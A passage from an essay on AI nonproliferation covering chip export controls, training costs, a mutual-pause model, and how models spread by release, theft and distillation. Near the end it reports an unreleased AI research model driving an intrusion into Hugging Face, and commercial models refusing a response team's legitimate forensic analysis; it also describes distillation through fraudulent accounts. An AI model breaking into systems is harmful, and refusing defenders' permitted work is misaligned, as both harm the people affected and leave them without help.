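Outsiders can detect large-scale use of AI chips about as easily as large-scale use of uranium. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips in one facility that consumes a great deal of power, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. Small shipments of chips are harder to detect because chips, unlike uranium, are not radioactive. Radioactivity helps customs officers detect uranium at a port and lets inspectors check a declaration against physical measurements. Inspectors can also take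 a sample from an enrichment plant to learn how far the operator has enriched the uranium, but a satellite cannot show whether the chips in a building are training military AI or recommending films.

Supply is more concentrated for advanced chips than for nuclear dual-use goods. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while a single company performs some steps in making advanced chips. They estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A government could therefore control them without restricting ordinary electronics. Manufacturers can also build controls into chips, which is impossible with uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that estimate their own location from signal delays, or that stop working unless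 the supplier renews a digital authorisation.

The comparison between fissile material and AI chips is weakest on civilian demand. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, so a state without nuclear weapons arouses suspicion if it seeks a lot of it. Almost every advanced economy wants AI chips for civilian uses. Military demand is broad as well. Horowitz argues that democracies want AI because it puts fewer soldiers at risk, autocracies because it reduces their reliance on people they do not trust, and rich countries with small populations because it replaces scarce recruits. Chip controls would be harder to maintain than nuclear controls were, because nearly every potential buyer wants the chips, while most of the states that could have built a bomb did not want one.

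Each new bomb needs its own uranium, but a chip that finishes one training run can start another the next day, so a smuggled chip adds computing power to every later project until it wears out. But chips soon fall behind newer ones, while uranium-235 remains usable indefinitely. If a government is concerned about a rival at the frontier, chips smuggled past its controls five years ago should worry it less than uranium lost at the same time.

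There is no clear amount of compute at which a model becomes a weapon. The IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms for uranium-235 is based on the physics of a chain reaction. President Biden set the best-known threshold for AI, 10²⁶ operations in a training run, in a 2023 executive order that his successor revoked. It was larger than any training run at the time, so it reflected the state of the industry rather than a known level of danger.

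Hendrycks and colleagues argue that compute determines a model's ability, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that went into models and their scores on standard tests, and steady improvement across fifteen orders of magnitude of compute. This is good evidence that a developer with far more compute will usually have a better model. It doesn't show how much compute makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms would change that amount. The relation is loose even for bombs. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium and the Hiroshima bomb about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, yet the Nagasaki explosion was larger.

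An AI programme that depends on a few large buildings is also exposed to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals could sabotage a training run by hacking or, as a last resort, by bombing the data centre, and that this threat would deter any state from a bid for dominance. They estimate that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, sabotage is a form of preventive war that demands much less of the attacker than an invasion, so it might be worth using against shifts in power too small to justify one. But it has to come before training ends, because once the owner has stored the weights elsewhere, destroying the data centre would eliminate the hardware and leave the model intact.

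### What a training run costs

Figures in Sastry and colleagues imply that a frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $520 million. They assume an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, of which a training run achieves 30 percent on average. The run would take around 94 million chip-hours, and renting one chip cost about $5.60 an hour. Sastry and colleagues say only that such a run would cost at least $100 million, which is roughly what the same assumptions give for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

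These are early 2024 prices, and they cover only the final run. A developer also pays for researchers, data and failed experiments. A state that owns its chips would pay less per hour but would have to buy all of them first.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. Sastry and colleagues cite projections in which a single leading system would cost about 2.2 percent of American GDP by 2032. That is similar to a year of spending on the Apollo programme and over five times the 0.4 percent that Hendrycks and colleagues give for the Manhattan Project. Sastry and colleagues doubt that anyone would spend so much unless the returns were immense. But if growth continues for even a few more years, few governments will be able to pay for a frontier model on their own.

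### The falling price of an old ability

A follower can match what the leader had a few years ago for less than the leader paid, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, made training much more efficient, although its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

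If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that costs C today will cost C/rᵗ after t years. The table shows this decline from $500 million for two values of r, alongside the cost of a new leading model, assuming that spending at the frontier doubles every year.

| Years from now | Same ability, r = 3 | Same ability, r = 6 | New leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
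| 0 | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $167 million | $83 million | $1 billion |
| 2 | $56 million | $14 million | $2 billion |
| 3 | $19 million | $2.3 million | $4 billion |

After three years at the slower rate, a medium-sized company could afford the original ability, and at the faster rate a well-funded university department could. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further in both cases. The cost of fissile material, by contrast, fell sharply only once, with the centrifuge, rather than year after year.

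The result depends heavily on r, and researchers disagree about its value. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is close to r = 3. Their uncertainty range was five to fourteen months. Over three years, the cost of matching a $500 million model would fall to $3.4 million at the fastest rate in that range and $84 million at the slowest.

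Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. The cost of matching an existing model may fall faster than the cost of advancing the frontier, because a developer who is catching up knows the result is possible and can often read how others achieved it. Some improvements also help mainly in very large training runs, so a small state that trains small models might gain less than average.

A falling price does not close the gap with the leader. In the third year of the table, at r = 3, the leader spends eight times as much as it did at the start and gets 27 times as much from each dollar, so its newest model has the equivalent of 216 times the original training compute. How much this gap matters to the follower depends on the task. A model that could plan an attack on an unprotected power station in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029 if the station is still unprotected, but a model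 meant to get past a rival's newest AI defences has to improve as those defences improve.

This is why Sastry and colleagues expect control over compute to influence when an ability spreads more than whether it does. They want governments to use the delay to build defences with the more powerful models that only large developers have. That is sensible, but it assumes that a good defence exists and that everyone who needs it can afford it.

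### Chip export controls in late 2026

The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, then refused licence applications unless the applicant could show exceptional circumstances, a policy that Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) calls a presumption of denial. In January 2026, BIS relaxed this policy with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and began to consider applications for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case.

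By November, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, Nvidia could sell the H200 and the weaker H20 to vetted Chinese firms, with a 25 percent charge on eligible chips, but could not sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The company then chose to stop shipments. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping any.

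A 25 percent charge raises a buyer's entry cost by an amount that a large company can absorb, while a refusal makes the buyer look for another route. Chinese firms have used at least two such routes.

Smuggling is one way around the export controls on AI chips. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes an American indictment in which the accused allegedly used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, so that an inspector would not notice that the real ones had gone to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* says that Blackwell Ultra chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. The Indian Express also reports a study in which researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models and interpreted them as signs of training on Blackwell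 hardware.

This evidence shows that Chinese developers get access to banned American chips despite the controls, but it gives little indication of how many. The patterns in the weights would not reveal whether a developer had smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. They do suggest that Chinese developers still consider these chips worth the effort of obtaining, which would be unlikely if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful.

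Renting computing power was the other route, and it was probably legal for a long time. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company could therefore use Nvidia chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought. A state that wants a nuclear bomb cannot use uranium remotely in this way, because it must physically possess the material.

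BIS (2026) announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers of covered chips now need a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another listed country. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It extends a requirement, in place since November 2023, for exporters to get a licence before selling advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS restated that requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing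 Items* (2026).

"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about speed, 750 H100s perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. They would need nearly three years to train GPT-4 and fourteen years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so a company that stays below the limit cannot train a frontier model quickly enough for it to be useful.

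A fixed limit will lose that effect as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then after three years the same 750 chips could train a model as good as GPT-4 in less than six weeks. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review such thresholds at least once a year and be ready to loosen them as well as tighten them, since an old limit can end up restricting goods that anyone can buy.

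The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The policy is meant to slow China, but it has also made entry harder for these countries, including Singapore and Brazil, which were on Horowitz's list of possible AI leaders or fast followers.

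It is too early to say how well the rule works. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that it "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that rented capacity mattered. But the rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one, and then issued the rule without it. The American government has also been divided. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, and dpa-AFX reports that the Treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of holding up tighter controls. Libya got its centrifuges when one supplier broke ranks, and a disagreement within one government can have a similar effect on the control of AI chips.

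Over a longer period, Chinese production matters more than smuggling or renting. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 of them that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and the number will change. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that refusing to sell chips to China gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American parts. In the meantime, a developer can use a larger number of lower-grade chips. Groves's uranium purchases failed to stop the Soviet Union for much the same reason.

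Introl, which sells services to data centres and is not a research body, claims that the controls have widened the American lead in total computing power. The claim is plausible and compatible with everything above, because a rival can fall further behind in computing power and still reach each level of ability a few years after the leader.

### Why a frozen lead does not stay safe

Even a restriction that stops the leader's advantage from shrinking gets weaker over time if the rival keeps adding chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows this for an agreement in which two powers both stop developing more capable AI. His model covers a mutual pause, not export controls, but the effect comes from growing stocks of chips, which may keep growing under either policy.

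The follower starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn as it gets closer, so it slows down. Let L be the leader's lead in ability, r the amount of ability that the follower's own research adds each month, and f the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. In the simplest version, where r is constant, the time it needs to catch up is

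T = ln(1 + fL/r)/f.

If learning from the leader closes 13.3 percent of the gap each month, and at first contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, then T is 12 months, twice the original lead.

If both sides stop improving their models for a year but keep installing chips, L stays the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so r doubles in a year. If the follower then breaks the agreement, the formula gives a catch-up time of about 8 months. After a two-year pause, r has quadrupled and the catch-up time is about 5 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the breakout, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months. In Bas and Coe's terms, λ rises during the pause even though the visible balance between the two sides does not change.

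The agreement becomes more expensive to monitor as the catch-up time shrinks, because the leader must inspect more intensively to find a secret programme before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, each side gains 1.5 from cooperation, in arbitrary units. Enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each side about 0.9 at the start of the pause and 1.8 after two years. The cost passes the gain at month 18.9, and from then on at least one side would rather race.

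That date depends on values that Gan chose for illustration. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, cooperation never starts. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the date comes earlier, at month 10.9. The model also assumes that drawing level with the frozen leader is enough to gain a decisive advantage, which might not be true. The general result, that a pause on new models gets harder to enforce as long as chips accumulate, is more robust than the dates. In the model, the catch-up time would hold steady if the two sides also stopped adding chips. In reality it would probably still fall, because people can improve algorithms without new hardware.

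Gan also compares ways to slow the follower down. He represents hardware restrictions in two ways. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader has a larger effect, lengthening the catch-up time to 14.9 months.

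The ranking follows largely from the assumption that the follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up. Under that assumption, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, but nobody has measured that share. If a follower did nearly all its own research, restrictions on chips would matter more and secrecy would matter less. But if Gan's figure is anywhere near right, a government that controls chips while letting its developers' methods and models leak is restricting the smaller source of the follower's progress.

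## How copying a trained model changes who has it

Gan's model assumes that a follower in AI makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader. The most direct way is to copy a trained model. The developer may publish the weights (open release), somebody may steal them, or another company may train its own model on the original's answers (distillation). All three cost much less than training a frontier model from scratch, but they differ in how much ability they transfer and how much control the developer keeps.

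### Release, theft and distillation

An open release costs the recipient almost nothing. Anyone may download the weights, run them in private, adapt them and pass them on. Many releases leave out the training data, so the recipient has the model but cannot repeat the training. The British government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer permanently gives up the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Some developers wait before releasing the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing its early model GPT-2 before publishing the largest version. The Chinese company Moonshot AI waited only eleven days with its Kimi K3.

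A thief gets the same kind of file as someone who downloads a public model, and possibly a better one, because developers often keep their most capable models to themselves. The thief has to pay for the operation and risk getting caught. No one has published a reliable estimate of what it costs to steal a well-guarded model, but the cost depends on the security around the model and has little to do with the price of training. Theft therefore saves the thief more as training gets more expensive.

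The best-known leak of a model was that of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. Kyle Dotterrer, an American army captain writing for the Modern War Institute, says that outsiders produced adapted versions within weeks. A person can also steal knowledge of how to build a model without taking the weights. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

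In distillation, a "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and developers train a "student" model on the results without needing the teacher's files. According to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system that is cheaper to run. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, expanded them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an already capable model that the Chinese company Alibaba had paid to train.

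The largest campaign a developer has reported involved 151 million exchanges. If each exchange cost ten cents, an invented figure, the answers would cost about $15 million, or 3 percent of the $520 million estimated above for a frontier training run. The copier would also have to train the student.

| Route | What the second actor gets | What it pays to copy | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
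| Open release | All the weights | Almost nothing | Nothing about copies already made |
| Theft | All the weights, perhaps of an unreleased model | The cost and risk of the operation | Guard later models better |
| Distillation | Some of the model's skills | The answers and the student's training | Close accounts and limit what the model reveals |

### When one state pays and others copy

To see how copying affects the decision to build a weapon, let the prize V in the contest model again be 100. After buying arms, each of n equal possessors then has 100/n² left to cover its cost of entry. Suppose developing the AI model costs 16 and copying it costs 1.

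| | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Possessors | 2 | 10 |
| Left to each after arms | 25 | 1 |
| Net gain of a developer | 9 | −15 |
| Net gain of a copier | – | 0 |
| Total spent on arms | 50 | 90 |

Without copying, a third developer would be left with about 11 after buying arms, less than the 16 it would have to pay to enter, so it stays out. With copying, states keep joining until the tenth just breaks even. The developer then shares the prize with nine others and must still pay for the original model.

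A purely military developer that expected this would either keep the model secret or not build it. If two states develop the model and it leaks to everyone with probability q, each expects to gain 9(1 − q) − 15q, or 9 − 24q. Building is worthwhile only if q is below 37.5 percent. Reducing the chance of a leak from 30 to 10 percent would raise each developer's expected gain by 4.8, almost a third of what the model cost.

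A single copier does much less damage. The developer still gains 9, but the copier gains 24, so each state would prefer the other to develop first.

These results are only an illustration. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that all ten states want the same prize and that the copies are as good as the original and arrive at the same time. It also assumes that the developer has no other income, which is wrong for AI, because companies train most frontier models to sell access to them. In the example, commercial revenue above 15 would more than cover the developer's loss, even if nine rivals had a copy.

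Companies can also profit from giving a model away. Commey suggests that an open release may win users for a developer's other products, set a technical standard, or make a competitor's product hard to sell. Armed forces can then use a model that somebody else paid to develop, much as the American services got nuclear warheads from another agency's budget. A military programme too expensive to justify on its own can therefore exist as a by-product of a commercial one. But this depends on developers still earning revenue once copies exist, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing ones.

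### A shorter monopoly

Copying also raises λ, the diffusion probability, because a rival no longer depends on its own research. Suppose that B has an 8 percent chance per period of developing the weapon itself and a separate 8 percent chance of copying it. Its total chance is about 15 percent, which cuts the expected length of A's monopoly from 12.5 periods to 6.5. In the earlier example from Bas and Coe, A attacked if λ exceeded about 14 percent, so the added chance of copying is enough to make A attack.

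The shorter monopoly matters because it leaves less time for a war to start. Suppose, in a second illustration, that war breaks out at a constant rate h while the monopoly lasts, and that the monopoly ends at a rate λ. The chance of war before it ends is

h/(h + λ).

If h is 1 percent a month and λ is 4 percent, the monopoly lasts about two years on average and the chance of war is 20 percent. If copying raises λ to 25 percent a month, the monopoly lasts about four months on average. The chance of war then falls to about 7 percent, even if the greater urgency doubles h to 2 percent. Copying would increase the chance of war only if it raised h above 6.25 percent a month.

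Nobody knows how much copying would raise h, but some things would limit the increase. A state may need more than a few months to prepare for war, as the United States would have after 1945. A lead of a few months may also shift power too little to be worth fighting over. If the weights are on the internet, A could stop B from using them only by destroying B's chips.

### How far open models lag

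An actor that cannot train a frontier model has to wait for a free one that is about as good, so the length of that wait is important. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's index of ability, which combines many tests, was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

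Epoch's data also show that a later developer can match an earlier model at much lower cost. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on the index, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi, about an eleventh as many. At the chip prices used above, the training computation would cost roughly $340 million for GPT-5 and $30 million for Kimi. Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, and the figures do not show how much of the saving came from better algorithms and how much from copying.

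The lag differs between tasks. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

UK AISI's study is more relevant to military use because it tested cyber operations. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released just under seven months before. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks and none had active defenders.

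The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

UK AISI warned that open models might not match the more recent jump in cyber ability of two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with an American government institute, soon showed a large gap between Kimi K3, an open model, and the most capable American models. When asked to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, the American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated network attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But it completed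 the whole attack once in ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before.

The lag for particular abilities can therefore be much longer than the four-month average. The average also doesn't show how the open models caught up. One would expect a short lag if Chinese developers had copied American models, but also if they had become good at building their own.

### What developers report about distillation

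American developers say copying is a large part of the explanation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Fortune (2026). ThePrint reports that Anthropic later put the number of Chinese laboratories at seven and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba.

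In September 2026, three American security agencies named six Chinese firms and accused them of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation.

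Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in these claims. Their Chinese rivals sell similar services for less, and evidence of copying would help justify tighter controls on them. Copying is also a flattering explanation, for the two companies, of how the rivals caught up. They have published figures for accounts and volumes, but IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published logs or training data to confirm the latest allegations, which rest largely on anonymous sources. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation.

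Chinese critics see a different motive behind Anthropic's claims. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-owned Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and says the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, but objects to fraudulent access and to the purpose of the copying.

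The Reuters review supports the claim that Chinese companies and universities distil American models, since some of their own papers describe doing so. It is much less certain that distillation explains China's progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

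The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, which might explain the model's weak cyber results. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from and would fall behind in that area. The results would also fit a decision by Moonshot to spend little effort on cyber skills. If the first explanation is right, a developer can protect a dangerous ability from distillation by never displaying it to the public, although someone who stole the weights would still get that ability.

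Developers can also make distillation harder in general. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. According to IBTimes UK, people familiar with the matter say the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI. Copiers need only one good teacher model, so a single developer's security mostly protects that developer and does little to reduce λ for the ability itself.

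### Armed forces that use open models

Open weights matter most to states that could not train their own model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have centres that offer AI chips. A country without such centres can still download a smaller model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it. A user who can adapt the model can also remove its safeguards.

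The clearest public evidence of military interest comes from China. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions including the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and answering questions for military decision-makers. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce this against the Chinese army. A few days after the report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

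In October 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military procurement notices referred repeatedly to DeepSeek's open models, and that the state arms maker Norinco had presented a vehicle that used one. Neither this report nor the one on ChatBIT proves that an open model has made a difference in combat. The ChatBIT researchers did not say whether the tool was in service, and procurement notices show only what the military wanted to buy. But the reports show that an army can start from a foreign model without permission and pay only for the adaptation.

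Because of the four-month lag, the army of a leading state has to start using a new model within four months to gain any lead from it. Dotterrer describes a US Defense Department directive to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release. If the department met that target, it would have about three months before an open model of similar general ability became available to everyone, but if it spent a year on testing, it would have no lead.

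### Whom withholding delays

A developer that keeps its weights secret delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. Commey uses a model to examine whether those people are mostly attackers or mostly defenders.

It distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the model, distil it or find a substitute elsewhere. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software. Opportunistic attackers act only if a capable model is easy to get. If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers obtain the model or a substitute at a yearly rate λ_S, and defenders do so at a yearly rate λ_D. Bas and Coe's λ, by contrast, is a probability per period. Each group's rate is the sum of the rates for all the routes open to it, so closing one route leaves the others open.

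Commey sets λ_S at 0.95 and λ_D at 0.70. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and an immediate release would raise its chance of having the model by the same amount.

| Group | Average wait if the weights are withheld | Chance of still lacking a model after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | No other route | 100% |

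On these numbers, withholding the model delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers. This holds whenever λ_S is greater than λ_D, provided that the model is equally useful to both. If it is much more useful for attack, release can add more to sophisticated attackers' capability than to defenders', even though the attackers would have found a substitute sooner. Opportunistic attackers gain the most from release, since they would otherwise have had nothing.

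Commey therefore compares the total benefits and harms of four policies:

- controlled access, in which users reach the model only through the developer;
- a defender-first period, in which selected defenders get the model early and a public release follows;
- immediate release with safeguards, which a skilled user can remove but which deter casual misuse;
- immediate release with minimal restrictions.

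With the basic settings, a defender-first period of 1.72 years does best, and release with safeguards does almost as well. Controlled access does clearly worse, and release with minimal restrictions does worst. The model limits the period to two years, and 1.72 is close to that limit, so the figure is not a recommendation.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of settings. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first period in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares depend on the range of settings, so they are not probabilities. A narrower range cuts the share for controlled access to 7.7 percent, and a wider one raises it to 32.3 percent. The patterns across settings are more informative than the shares. Controlled access is rarely best when there is little opportunistic misuse, but it is best in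 38 percent of the combinations with the most misuse. It also does better when sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

In a simpler version of the model, a single attacker speed separates the cases where control is better from those where release is better. Let θ be the welfare lost by releasing the model when attackers have no other route, divided by the harm they would do if they had it from the start. With a discount rate ρ, the threshold is

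λ_S* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

Commey uses a discount rate of 0.35 a year. At a θ of 0.5, release is better if attackers would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. At a θ of 0.8, they would have to find one in under nine months on average. If θ is 1 or more, because misuse is severe or the damage irreversible, control is better however quickly they would find one.

A defender-first period helps only if defenders use it. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, and τ the length of the period. The chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

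μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

With Commey's μ of 2.5, a defender needs about five months on average and has a 70 percent chance of success within a year. If an open rival appears after four months, roughly Epoch's average lag, the chance drops to 50 percent. In another of Commey's cases, where defenders need two years and attackers need three months, the chance of success within a year is only 11 percent.

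None of these rates comes from data. Commey warns that the lag between release dates differs from the time an attacker needs, which nobody has measured. But one incident shows how withholding weights can hurt defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its response team asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. OpenAI's investigation found that one of its unreleased research models had driven most of the intrusion, so keeping that model's weights secret had not prevented the attack. This is a single case, and Hugging Face may have been unusually well equipped to run an open model.

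### Restriction and time to adapt

The strongest argument for restriction is that some people cannot be deterred. Hendrycks and colleagues think that threats of sabotage can restrain rival states, but not terrorists, who may have nothing to lose. They therefore want governments to keep the most dangerous AI abilities from terrorists by guarding model weights as well as tracking chips, and they argue that rival states share this interest. In Commey's terms, terrorists are the group with no other route, against which withholding works best. If a model could help a small group cause a pandemic, the harm from one success might outweigh all the benefits of release.

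Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that restriction mainly delays the spread of dangerous abilities. Because the cost of matching an existing model keeps falling, governments trying to keep a dangerous ability scarce would have to control more and more ordinary computers and watch more and more people. Toner calls the interval before the ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to build defences, such as better security for critical software and better detection of disease outbreaks.

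The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Restriction can lengthen the buffer, and a longer buffer makes Toner's proposal more useful. They disagree about how long a government can keep an ability scarce, and how far it should restrict people's freedom to gain more time. The falling cost of training supports Toner on the first question. Whether the time is enough depends on the threat. A software company can fix a known flaw in weeks, so even four months may be useful to it. New vaccines and the factories to make them can take years, so four months would do little to provide them. The argument for trying to gain even a short delay is stronger in that case, because there is no quick defence.

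American developers cannot ensure that delay on their own. Chinese companies built the open models in UK AISI's tests, and export controls on chips cannot stop them from publishing weights they have already trained. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights secret, an attacker may only have to wait until a Chinese company releases a comparable model.

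## What a copier still has to pay for

An actor that downloads or steals a model's weights cannot use them until it also has chips to run the model and people who know how to apply it. Commey therefore distinguishes the date an actor obtains a model from the date it can use the model effectively. If the actor can gather the missing inputs at the same time, the slowest one determines when it is ready, but the delays add up if it has to finish one step before starting the next.

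Suppose an army needs one month to get a model's weights, four to get the chips and twelve to train operators. It can do all three at once, but then needs another six months to connect the model to its other systems, so it is ready after eighteen months. If a company publishes the weights tomorrow, the army is still ready after eighteen months. Easier copying raises λ, the diffusion probability, only when the weights are what the rival is waiting for.

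### Running the model

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Suppose an actor runs 1,000 agents, meaning copies of a model that work through tasks on their own, and each produces 50 tokens a second around the clock. Together they produce

1,000 × 50 × 86,400 = 4.32 billion tokens a day.

In October 2026 the French company Mistral listed its new model, Large 4, at $4.18 per million output tokens. At that price, running the agents costs about $18,000 a day, or $6.6 million a year, and the cost rises in proportion to the number of agents.

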